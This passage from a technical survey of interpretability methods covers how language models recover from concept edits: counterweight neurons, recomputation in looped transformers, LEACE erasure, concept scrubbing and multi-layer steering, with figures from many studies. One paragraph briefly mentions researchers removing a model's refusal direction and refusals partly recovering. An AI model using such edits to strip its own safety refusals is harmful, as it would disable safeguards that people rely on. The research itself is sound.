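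A straight-line response isn't enough to tell which column applies. The reserve contributes 0 at dose 1 and 1 at dose 0, which fits the law with $\mathrm{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-1$. A reserve that takes over gradually is also a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. The quantity that matters for an edit is $\mathrm{own}_r$, the contribution that remains once the signal is gone.

Ahmad and colleagues found both kinds. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, 27 of the 34 counterweights had a negative $\mathrm{own}_r$. Like the Mistral neuron in the last layer, they would keep pushing against the right answer without the signal, so replacing their activations too would raise the margin and undo part of the edit's effect. But one direction in a layer 22 attention head of Mistral had an $\mathrm{own}_r$ of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It contributed about 0.22 in the ordinary run and 0.30 without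 the signal, using information from another route. Removing it as well would weaken the answer further. Ahmad and colleagues measured such directions one at a time, so the effect of removing all of them together is unknown.

The name task also seems to involve both released opposition and a reserve. The copy-suppression head opposes the name movers in every run. The backup heads also have negative slopes, but several of them write the right name after the name movers are ablated, so they can't be supplying only released opposition. Gong and colleagues measured extra damage when they removed both groups together, but this doesn't show that there is a reserve, because the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects in both columns of the table (1 > 1 − 1 and 2 > 1 + 0). A better test is whether removing both groups does more damage than removing the name movers alone.

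According to the counterweight account, a concept edit can trigger extra compensation by overshooting. If projection sets a signal to zero and zero lies beyond the midpoint between having the concept and lacking it, the edit partly reverses the signal, and counterweights will push the output back towards the original answer. In Gemma, when the experimenters fully reversed the verdict neurons' signal, one later neuron restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. Setting the signal to the midpoint would avoid this extra compensation.

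Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that counterweights also explain why refusals partly recover after researchers remove a model's refusal direction, but they haven't tested this. The recovery could equally come from a reserve that detects harmful requests in another way. Removing the later components as well would reduce refusals further only if the recovery came from such a reserve.

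## How a concept survives an edit at one layer

A logit can recover after an ablation without the removed concept coming back. To check whether the concept has come back, researchers have to look for it in the activations after the edit and in the text the model then writes.

### Four routes

Suppose a researcher projects the French direction out of the residual stream after layer 5, and the model still replies in French. One possible reason is that another direction at layer 5 also represents French. If the researcher edited only the last token, attention heads in later layers could also copy the French signal from earlier tokens. Even if the edit covered every token, the stream would still represent the words themselves, and a later layer could recompute the French feature from words like "le" and "chat". Or the reply may begin in English and switch to French after a sentence, once the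 model's input includes its own English words, which don't match the French prompt.

| Route | Where the concept reappears | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy along another direction | At the edited layer, if a new probe looks for it | Removing more directions at that layer |
| Attention to unedited tokens | At the edited token, after a later attention layer | Editing every token, or blocking attention to the unedited ones |
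| Recomputation | At a later layer, even after an edit at every token | Removing what the later layer computes it from, or editing later layers too |
| Correction in the text | Only after the model has written some tokens | Replacing the words written so far |

It can be hard to tell whether an edit missed a copy of the concept or later layers recomputed it. An ordinary transformer has no path around the residual stream, so if an edit covers every token, anything that later layers recover must have been in the edited activations in some form. That could be the concept itself or only the information needed to recompute it.

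### Probing after the edit

A probe trained before the edit can fail even though the concept is still present. Suppose an edit halves the component along the concept's direction. The old probe's scores shrink, but a new probe with weights twice as large recovers them exactly. The preprint *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested an edit of this kind, a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting any. Newly trained probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after the edit, averaged over three models and seven target properties.

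LEACE, a stricter method from 2023, prevents every linear probe from recovering a property. But the property can return almost immediately. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from the residual stream. One attention step later, a probe could predict the measure with an $R^2$ of 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model, so the recovery didn't need an MLP. The study doesn't establish whether the model recomputed the old representation or formed a different one, and the model processes astronomical data, not language.

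### Recomputation in looped models

The clearest evidence of recomputation comes from looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. In the preprint *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes each token through its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125, which repeated a four-layer core 16 times in their experiments.

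To find a word's direction at a layer, they averaged the Jacobian from that layer's activations $h_v$ to a later target state $h_t$, here the end of the loop. If $u$ is the word's unembedding vector, the direction is

$$d=\frac{J_v^\top u}{\|J_v^\top u\|},\qquad J_v=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right].$$

On average, a small push along $d$ raises the word's logit at the target more than an equal push in any other direction.

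Wang and Reid took 42 questions that Ouro answered correctly and projected out the direction for each question's concept. All 42 answers stayed correct when they removed the direction only in loop 2. The answers do depend on the direction, because removing it in loops 2 to 4 left only 71% correct, while removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer.

Wang and Reid then removed ten word directions at each position in loop 2, choosing the ten that together best reconstructed the activation. Only 6 of the 42 answers survived. They conclude that later loops can rebuild one deleted direction but not the wider content around it.

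Ouro makes this a cleaner test than an edit in an ordinary transformer, because loop 3 has exactly the same layers as loop 2. In an ordinary transformer, the layers after the edit have different weights from the earlier ones, so a researcher doesn't know whether they can compute the concept at all.

The other feature is that Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token. Each loop turns its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop encodes them again. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and found "Italy" in the activations of both loop 2 and loop 3. But when they used the average Jacobian to carry the loop 2 activations into loop 3, the "Italy" signal was only about a tenth of what loop 3 contained. If the concept had simply stayed in the residual stream, more of the signal should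 have carried over, as happened across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

Wang and Reid also saw later loops undo an edit. In loop 2, they replaced the concept with another one, such as a different country, that implied a different answer. In the trials where this failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to rank 1. Replacing the concept only in loop 4, the last loop, often failed too, but there the original answer already ranked first when the loop began, and the edit wasn't strong enough to displace it.

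The fall from 42 answers to 6 is harder to interpret. The nine extra directions may have included other copies of the concept, which the narrow edit missed. They may also have included the answer itself and anything else the model needed for the question. As a control, Wang and Reid removed ten directions for random words, which left 87% to 97% of answers correct. But this control probably removes much less of an activation than the wider edit, which removed the ten directions that best reconstruct it.

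Huginn gives more direct evidence that a model can recompute a concept from the input, because it receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition, and an edit to the running state doesn't change that prompt. Removing ten directions in a window of repetitions before the final window left 27 of 28 answers correct, while the same edit in the final window left none correct.

When Wang and Reid cut off the repeated input from repetition 8 onwards, the answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and soon to about 40,000, the rank expected by chance. When they swapped in the encoding of a different prompt partway through, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. Without the input, the state preserves a concept for only about two repetitions.

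Neither design matches an ordinary transformer, which runs its early layers once and never receives the prompt again. Its later layers have to work from what the edit left in the stream, including at other tokens. Training Ouro on every loop's output may also encourage a kind of rebuilding that ordinary training doesn't. The Qwen results can't settle whether an ordinary transformer rebuilds a concept after an edit at one layer, because Wang and Reid edited that model across layers 24 to 48. In Qwen, removing ten directions did little more damage than removing one, with 64% of answers surviving compared with 72%.

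### When the choice of layer hardly matters

If later layers of ordinary transformers rebuilt a concept, an early edit should leave more of it at the output than a late one. Henry's preprint on concept allocation zones is relevant, although it made a different prediction. Henry expected projection to work best in the middle of the region where a concept forms, suppressing the concept most with the least damage to unrelated text.

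The prediction failed. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT (an older family of open models), the concept's direction persisted after the region where it forms, and projecting it out at any of these later layers suppressed the concept about equally. Edits in the late layers did the least damage to other abilities, so the best place to edit was after the region. In Qwen and Gemma models, the choice of layer mattered more.

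A single signal that stays in the residual stream would also produce the first pattern, which Henry calls redundant encoding, because removing the signal at any layer removes it from every later layer. If each layer instead wrote a new copy, later edits would suppress the concept more. Something like this appears across separate regions. For temporal order in Pythia-1.4B, ablation in a region around layer 4 reduced the separation between the two groups of passages by 46.5%, while ablation in a region around layer 12 reduced it by 77.5%.

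The directions at a shallow peak and a deep peak also differ, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept. Later layers may therefore separate the passages along a direction that an early edit did not edit. Henry can't tell whether these are two encodings or one whose direction changes gradually across layers.

A concept can survive an edit because the edit is too narrow. In Gemma 2, removing one direction had a weak effect, but replacing whole activations with those from a contrasting passage transferred the concept almost completely. Henry takes this to mean that the model spreads the concept over many directions.

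These results concern geometry more than behaviour. Projecting out the difference in means sets the separation to zero at the edited layer by construction, so only the separation that remains at the final layer is informative. In a small behavioural test, editing at a peak did no better than editing at a matched control layer. The model families also differ in age, so something other than how they encode concepts may explain the contrast between them.

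### Later layers and small disturbances

Later layers might also undo an edit without responding specifically to the concept, if they shrink any small disturbance. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports evidence for this. Adding a concept's vector to the residual stream lowered the cosine similarity between the edited and unedited streams, but the similarity returned towards 1 over later layers, and the disturbance along the added direction decayed roughly exponentially.

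Both measurements could change without any correction. The residual stream grows with depth, so a disturbance of constant length becomes relatively smaller. If a perpendicular disturbance of length 3 is added to a stream of length 10, the cosine between the original and disturbed streams is 0.96. If the original stream then grows to length 100 while the disturbance stays the same, the cosine rises above 0.999. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) finds that relative errors shrink in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B for this reason. The decay along the added direction could partly be feature drift, since a disturbance that turns has a smaller component along its old direction.

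*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports less reassuring results for the disturbance's absolute size. A small disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank only in the last layers.

The effect also depends on direction. In the preprint *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer by increasing angles and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. In six models, small rotations had little effect, and rotations towards a single concept, such as gender or wealth, caused more change than rotations towards a mixture of two concepts.

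To quantify this, they modelled the response to a disturbance $v$ as a function of $\sum_i w_i|f_i\cdot v|^p$, where the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to each. If $p$ is 2 and two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has the same effect as either one alone. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large to have the same effect. They found $p\approx2.3$ for concept directions, a factor of about 1.05, and $p\approx2$ for random directions.

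The difference is only 5%, but it suggests that later layers are slightly less likely to absorb an edit along a real concept direction than one along an arbitrary direction. However, these experiments added a direction to unrelated text rather than removing a concept that was present.

Patrawala and colleagues identify one possible source of such selectivity. In the models where neighbouring layers partly reverse each other, the next layer almost completely cancels what the previous one wrote along some directions and reinforces it along fewer others.

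### Correction during generation

A model can also correct itself in the text it generates while the edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five Llama and Gemma models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it with an SAE feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing and sitting, interrupted itself with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability fairly well.

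Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. For the other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the last attempt was better in under 1% of responses. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses responses that drift back to the topic without one.

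McKenzie and colleagues chose the steering layers partly because they showed the effect well. They steered the 70B model at layer 33, although the SAE came from layer 50, because steering at layer 33 gave clearer examples of recovery. They tried two layers in the 27B Gemma model and kept the one with more recoveries. The reported recovery rates therefore describe favourable conditions. The mismatch between layers 33 and 50 might also have changed what the feature did, but directions computed from Wikipedia articles at the steering layer gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

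Much of the recovery comes from the model processing its own earlier text. McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings from steered responses and gave them to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart even when the model does not detect steering in its activations.

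How the model stays on topic after the restart is less clear. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no preceding text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text to continue from therefore explains about half of the improvement. For the rest, the correction's wording may be better context than an ordinary passage, or the model may counteract the steering in some other way. Setting 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, while zeroing matched random features did not reduce successful recoveries.

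This study added an unwanted concept, so it doesn't show whether models also write a deleted concept back into their text. A test that measures only the next token would miss this behavior.

### Relearning after further training

In all of these cases the model's weights stay fixed, but a model can also relearn a concept if training continues after the edit. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to label names in text, zeroed the weights of the half of the neurons most associated with place names, and then retrained the models. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the F1 score for all kinds of names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data.

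The concept had moved to neurons in earlier layers, often ones that already responded to similar words. But the retraining used labelled names, so it taught the concept again. The pruning may not have been very specific either, since in DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the place-name neurons. Because the pruned DistilBERT performed badly until training resumed, its recovery is not evidence that the concept survived the edit.

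## Removing a concept at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept after an edit at one layer, researchers can edit those layers too. A concept's direction usually changes from layer to layer, so how much of the concept this removes depends on which direction they project out at each one.

### The same direction at every layer

The simplest procedure projects one direction $v$ out of the residual stream after every layer and at every token, so no layer passes on any signal along $v$. Within each layer, the MLP can still read what attention has just written along $v$, unless the researcher also projects $v$ out between attention and the MLP.

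Repeating the projection removes whatever each layer newly writes along $v$, but it doesn't remove a copy of the concept along another direction. Suppose a later layer represents the concept along $w$, which has a cosine of 0.285 with $v$, the average that Henry found between the start and end of a region. Then

$$w=0.285\,v+0.958\,u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$ and all three vectors have length one. If the stream carries $10w$, projecting out $v$ leaves $9.58u$. A component that reads along $w$ still receives $9.58\times0.958\approx9.2$, or 92% of the original signal. A component that reads along $u$ receives 9.58 both before and after the edit. Projecting out $v$ again at the next layer changes nothing, because $9.58u$ has no component along $v$.

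For a cosine of $c$, the share that remains along $w$ is $1-c^2$. Henry's other averages give a sense of the range:

| Cosine | Where Henry measured it | Signal left along $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Two estimates at the same layer | 6% |
| 0.83 | One layer past the end of a region | 31% |
| 0.62 | The fastest turn between neighbouring layers | 62% |
| 0.285 | Start and end of a region | 92% |

These shares hold only if the signal along $w$ would exist without the signal along $v$. In the original French example it would not, because layer 6 computed it from the signal along $v$.

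Removing a single fixed direction can still change behaviour a lot. The preprint *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model, using half of the data, and projected it out at all 80 layers. An unwanted type of response fell from 21 of 50 runs to 9. With a direction estimated from the other half of the data, it fell from 23 to 5. Projecting out a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. The remaining cases could come from a rotated copy of the concept, but the estimate was also imprecise, since the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.82.

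### Why directions go stale

A researcher can instead use a separate direction for each layer. The easy way is to measure the concept's direction at every layer of the unedited model, then apply all the projections together. But each edit changes what later layers receive and write, so the measured directions may no longer match those in the edited model.

In the version of the French example where layer 6 detects French from the words themselves, projecting out $(1,0)$ after layer 5 leaves $(0,3)$ after layer 6. The direction measured there in the unedited model, $(1,3)$, no longer matches what remains, so projecting out $(1,3)$ subtracts $(0.9,2.7)$ and leaves $(-0.9,0.3)$.

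| Procedure | Removed after layer 5 | Removed after layer 6 | Signal left | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,3)$ | 3 |
| Directions from the unedited model | $(1,0)$ | $(1,3)$ | $(-0.9,0.3)$ | 0.95 |
| Directions refitted in order | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| One edit, after layer 6 only | – | $(1,3)$ | $(0,0)$ | 0 |

The stale projection also puts some signal back along $(1,0)$, with the opposite sign. In the last row, a single edit after layer 6 removes all of the signal, so adding the earlier edit makes the result worse.

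Refitting avoids this problem by working from the first layer to the last. The researcher edits one layer, runs the edited activations through the next, and then measures the next direction. If the early edit has prevented the later signal, the researcher finds no difference and leaves that layer unedited. A projection fitted before the early edit would still remove everything along $(1,3)$, including unrelated information.

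### One site or several

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry tested edits at several sites in three models. A site is the layer just after a region where the concept's separation peaks, or the final layer for the last region. For every concept with more than one region, Henry tried every combination of sites, projecting out each region's final direction at its site, and measured how much separation remained at the model's final layer. The tests covered 42 pairs of model and concept.

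| | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| Deepest site was the best single site | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Editing only earlier sites reduced separation at the deepest | 11 | 10 | 16 |
| Editing all sites beat the best single site | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Average gain from editing all sites | −0.103 | −0.089 | +0.061 |

The gain is measured in percentage points of separation removed. In Pythia, editing every site removed about 10 points less than editing only the best one.

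The deepest site's success in 40 of 42 cases may have little to do with the concept. That site is at or next to the final layer, where Henry measured the result, so almost no layers remain to restore the separation. Henry did not control for depth in this comparison. Suppression was still only partial, which is surprising because the edit sets the separation to zero where it is made.

In another of Henry's experiments, editing all the sites of a concept did better than editing the same number of control layers at matched depths in only 53.3% of 493 cases, about what chance would give. Comparisons that don't match depth can be misleading. Editing all the sites, 2.57 on average, did better than editing one control layer in 94.5% of 382 cases, but that layer was also much shallower. The choice of direction matters much more. Projecting out the concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3%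 on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The 66.3% average leaves out 21 cases, mostly from the two smallest GPT-2 models, where the edit often increased the separation.

Henry suggests stale directions as one explanation for the losses in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. The French example shows that stale directions can produce this pattern, in which one late edit works better than two edits. However, the explanation is untested, and later layers might instead compensate for the early edits by writing more of the concept.

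The Qwen results don't settle whether the stale-direction account is right either. Earlier edits changed the separation at the deepest site most in Qwen, by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.25 in Pythia and 0.15 in GPT-2 XL. If larger changes always made directions staler, Qwen should have done worst. But an early edit can shrink a later difference without changing its direction, in which case the old direction still fits. The account is therefore right only if early edits turned later directions more in Pythia and GPT-2 XL than in Qwen, which Henry didn't measure. Henry proposes refitting each later direction after the earlier edits, which would test the account directly.

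Qwen also has a different attention design from the other two models, but one model isn't enough evidence that this is the reason. Henry had already withdrawn a similar claim about attention designs after testing more models.

### What LEACE guarantees

Refitting determines when to measure a direction, but not how to make sure that removing it is enough. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, address this for linear readers. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, relies on a proof that three conditions are equivalent:

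- The average activation is the same for every class, such as French and not French.
- No coordinate of the activations has any covariance with the class labels.
- No linear predictor of the class does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

The first condition implies the third because of Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. If every class has the same average activation, the predictor can do no better than if it received the same input every time.

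Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by expected squared distance. It centres and whitens the activations (rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions), finds the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a concept with two classes, this reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d}\,d,$$

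where $d$ is the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, assumed invertible.

Ordinary projection also subtracts a multiple of $d$, but the multiple depends only on the activation's dot product with $d$. Suppose $d=(1,1)$ and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 9. The second coordinate varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept, so it is a poor guide to how much to subtract. If an activation is 6 above average in that coordinate and average in the other, projecting the centred activation subtracts $(3,3)$, while LEACE subtracts only $(0.6,0.6)$. Both methods make the class averages equal, but the average squared change is 5 for projection and 1.8 for LEACE.

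A nonlinear reader can still detect a concept when tokens with and without it have the same average activation. If French tokens have a value of 3 or −3 along some direction equally often and all other tokens have 0, both averages are 0, but squaring the value distinguishes the French tokens from the others. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, report that projection and LEACE can both leave information that a quadratic reader recovers. A guarantee against linear readers also doesn't cover the model's own later layers, because they compute nonlinear functions. MLPs apply a nonlinear function, and when a token attends to itself, the attention score multiplies two linear readings of the same vector.

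The guarantee also concerns the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover differences within groups defined by another task, or how well a linear score ranks examples. Women and men can have the same average activation overall and still differ among nurses or among surgeons. Belrose and colleagues' own test on short biographies, in which a classifier predicted each person's profession from BERT's final activations, illustrates this problem with groups. Erasing gender from the activations reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised a profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they trained a new classifier on the edited activations.

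Finally, a researcher has to estimate the averages from a sample. Henry reports that projecting out a difference in means in Gemma 2 2B left the concept just as easy to classify on held-out passages. In GPT-2, the same edit lowered the classifier's score from 0.995 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. LEACE would face the same difficulty with too few examples.

### From one layer to all of them

Belrose and colleagues first used LEACE to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT one layer at a time. The edits had only mild effects on word prediction up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. Iterative nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17.

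In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran a stricter comparison on BERT, also without editing every layer. They tested whether removing a property did more damage than removing the same number of random directions. The unedited model predicted words with 94.1% accuracy.

| Property removed | Iterative projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
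|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, iterative projection removed over 750 directions and did less damage than random projections, so its effect can't be attributed to removing either property. LEACE removed at most 45 directions and always did more damage than its control.

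Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the edited model the correct labels for the property. Accuracy rose to 96.6–96.8% after LEACE and to 87.1–96.6% after iterative projection. They take this as evidence that LEACE removed little besides the property. But accuracy after LEACE ended above the original 94.1%, so the labels raised it by more than the edit had lowered it, and some damage could be going undetected.

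Removing so few directions makes it practical to edit every layer. Belrose and colleagues call their procedure concept scrubbing, and it refits in order:

1. Collect the activations at the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the edit and run the edited activations through that layer.
3. Fit LEACE to the resulting activations at the next layer, and continue to the last.

They warn that fitting every layer on the unedited model may fail to erase the concept completely. Fitting the layers in order takes more resources, because it requires either storing the activations of all the training text, up to 500 gigabytes in their experiments, or recomputing them at each layer.

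They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models, using about four million tokens to fit the edits and another four million to test them. A separate program supplied the part-of-speech labels. At every layer, the control instead removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the average loss in bits per byte of text, so higher values mean worse predictions. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

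| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | Scrubbed | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The random control partly supports this, since removing a random subspace at every layer does little harm. But three of the scrubbed Pythia models predict worse than the frequency baseline, and a model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should still get some use from context. The edits have probably damaged something else as well, or produced activations that later layers can't process normally.

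The random control can't exclude this, because a random subspace usually contains much less of what the model uses than one chosen for its correlation with word classes. The result also depends on the removal method. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates gave losses between 3.16 and 4.69, worse than the frequency baseline in every model. Belrose and colleagues note that using only this method would have overstated the importance of parts of speech. LEACE may also overstate their importance, though by less.

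The experiment also doesn't measure the advantage of refitting, because it includes no comparison with LEACE edits fitted to the unedited model. In these models, Belrose and colleagues edited the input to each transformer block just after normalisation. The normalised vector is a copy, so their edit removes the linear information from what the blocks receive but leaves it in the residual stream.

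### Training against a concept at several layers

Researchers can also train a network not to represent a concept, which lets all its layers adapt together. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues did this with image networks in *Deep Concept Removal* (2023). At each chosen layer, they fitted a linear classifier to detect the concept and added the squared length of its weight vector to the training loss. If the layer contains no linear information about the concept, the best weight vector is zero. The classifiers change as the network trains, so their directions stay up to date. They also normalised the activations so that the network couldn't lower the penalty by scaling them up.

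One test of the method used handwritten digits over a striped background, where the angle of the stripes revealed the digit. A network that learned to rely on the stripes would fail on plain digits. In two small networks, a penalty on the second-to-last layer alone produced up to 98% accuracy on plain digits. A third network reached only 84%, but adding a penalty at its widest middle layer raised this to about 98%.

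In a 14-layer network, the choice of layers mattered more than their number. Klochkov and colleagues recommend penalising layers whose output is much larger than the next layer's, which here were layers 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 13. The results below are averages over three training runs. (The column labels in the original table appear to be swapped, and this version follows the paper's description of the results.)

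| Layers penalised | Striped training digits | Plain test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 8, 11, 13 | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| 4, 7, 10, 13 | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 100% | 57.7% |
| 3, 5, 9 | 100% | 19.7% |

Removing the concept at four well-chosen layers worked much better than removing it at five others. The fall in training accuracy from 100% to about 91% isn't necessarily damage, because a network that can't detect the stripes has lost an easy way to identify the digit.

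Good accuracy on plain digits shows that the network no longer depends on the stripes, but it may still represent them. Training against a concept can move it to another direction or into a nonlinear form, as Fel and colleagues describe, although newly trained linear probes recovered the concept in most of their settings.

### Suppression and lost capability

Editing every layer can harm a model less than scrubbing parts of speech does. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited the concepts of race and gender in models screening job applicants. Before the edit, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, even if it also told the model not to discriminate.

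At each layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for each of the two groups, took the difference between the averages and divided every coordinate by its standard deviation. They then moved each activation's component along the resulting direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gap in interview rates between the groups fell to under 1% in most cases and stayed below 2.5% in all. The directions came from simple synthetic prompts but worked on real résumés. They also worked when the only hint of an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network.

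The edits did little damage to general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral models and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3. In preliminary tests, setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint left some models, including Gemma 3, unable to give valid answers. This is consistent with the warning in the work on counterweights that zero can be an extreme value. Karvonen and Marks computed a direction for each layer but don't describe refitting them, so an edit can be useful even if the directions are stale. Their results don't show that every layer needed editing, or that the models no longer represented race and gender.

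The contrast with scrubbing comes partly from the choice of concept. Predicting almost any word requires some grammar, so removing part-of-speech information would hurt a language model even if the edit were perfect. But an applicant's race has little to do with answering MMLU questions. A drop in general performance therefore measures unwanted damage only if the test leaves out tasks that need the concept.

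Another way to limit the damage is to edit fewer weights. The preprint *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) identifies a concept's features separately at each layer and changes only the MLP neurons most involved in them. It removes the concept's direction from both the weights that detect a pattern and those that write the result. This changes under 3% of MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B-it and under 5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But a small number of neurons can still have a large effect, as in Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, so comparing the damage from two methods is fair only if they suppress the concept equally.

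## Steering a concept at several layers

Steering at several layers can beat steering at one simply because it adds a larger total vector to the residual stream. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 1 after each of 12 layers, and the layers themselves don't respond. The 12 additions sum to a vector of length 12 if they all point the same way, and about 3.5 ($\sqrt{12}$) if they are perpendicular to one another. Projecting out a direction doesn't accumulate in this way, since projecting out the same direction a second time has no further effect.

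Researchers have to match the total steering strength when they compare one layer with several, and add both vectors at the same layers when they compare two kinds of steering vector. Both comparisons also need to hold fluency equal, because strong enough steering will suppress toxic language by making the model write nonsense. The evidence comes from 2026 preprints, none of which applies all of these controls.

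### Twelve layers against one

The closest attempt to match strength is by Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*. They steered Qwen3.5-9B, acting as a tutor, towards one of seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain a step. For each move, they learned a vector at every other layer from 6 to 28. The model wrote replies, a second model labelled the move in each one, and training adjusted the vectors to favour replies $y^+$ with the right move over replies $y^-$ with another. It did this by increasing

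$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_V(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_V(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)},$$

where $\pi_V$ is the probability that the steered model gives a reply and $\pi_0$ is the probability without steering. Training adjusts all 12 vectors together, so each one is fitted to a stream that already carries the earlier pushes.

For comparison, Fawzi and colleagues steered at layer 20 alone, scaling its vector to match the combined length of the 12 layers' vectors. On 30 conversations, steering at 12 layers produced each of the seven intended moves significantly more often than steering at layer 20 alone.

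This match may have put layer 20 at a disadvantage, because it received the whole push at once. The paper's phrase "comparable total injected-vector magnitude" could describe either way of adding up the lengths in the example above, and the larger total would push layer 20 more than three times as hard as the smaller one. Even the 12-layer version lost fluency sharply above a strength of 2, not far beyond the 1.5 used in the comparison. Layer 20 might have done better with a gentler push.

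Layer 20 may also have been a poor choice. Fawzi and colleagues took it from earlier work on Qwen models, but in their own tests the early layers mattered most. Removing the vectors at layers 6 to 12 hurt six of the seven moves. Removing those at layers 14 to 20 hurt three, and removing those at layers 22 to 28 hurt none and improved one. The last result suggests that total strength isn't all that matters, since the push became weaker without any loss. Vectors trained for the four early layers alone were competitive with all 12 on several moves. The experiment shows that steering at 12 layers beats steering at layer 20, but a single early layer might have come closer to the 12-layer result.

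### Linking features across layers

A researcher can also build the vectors from SAE features. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) chooses features that are connected across layers, much as in the flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues. In Gemma 2 2B, it uses layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, and links a feature at one of these layers to a feature at the next if both are active on the same prompt and their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.10.

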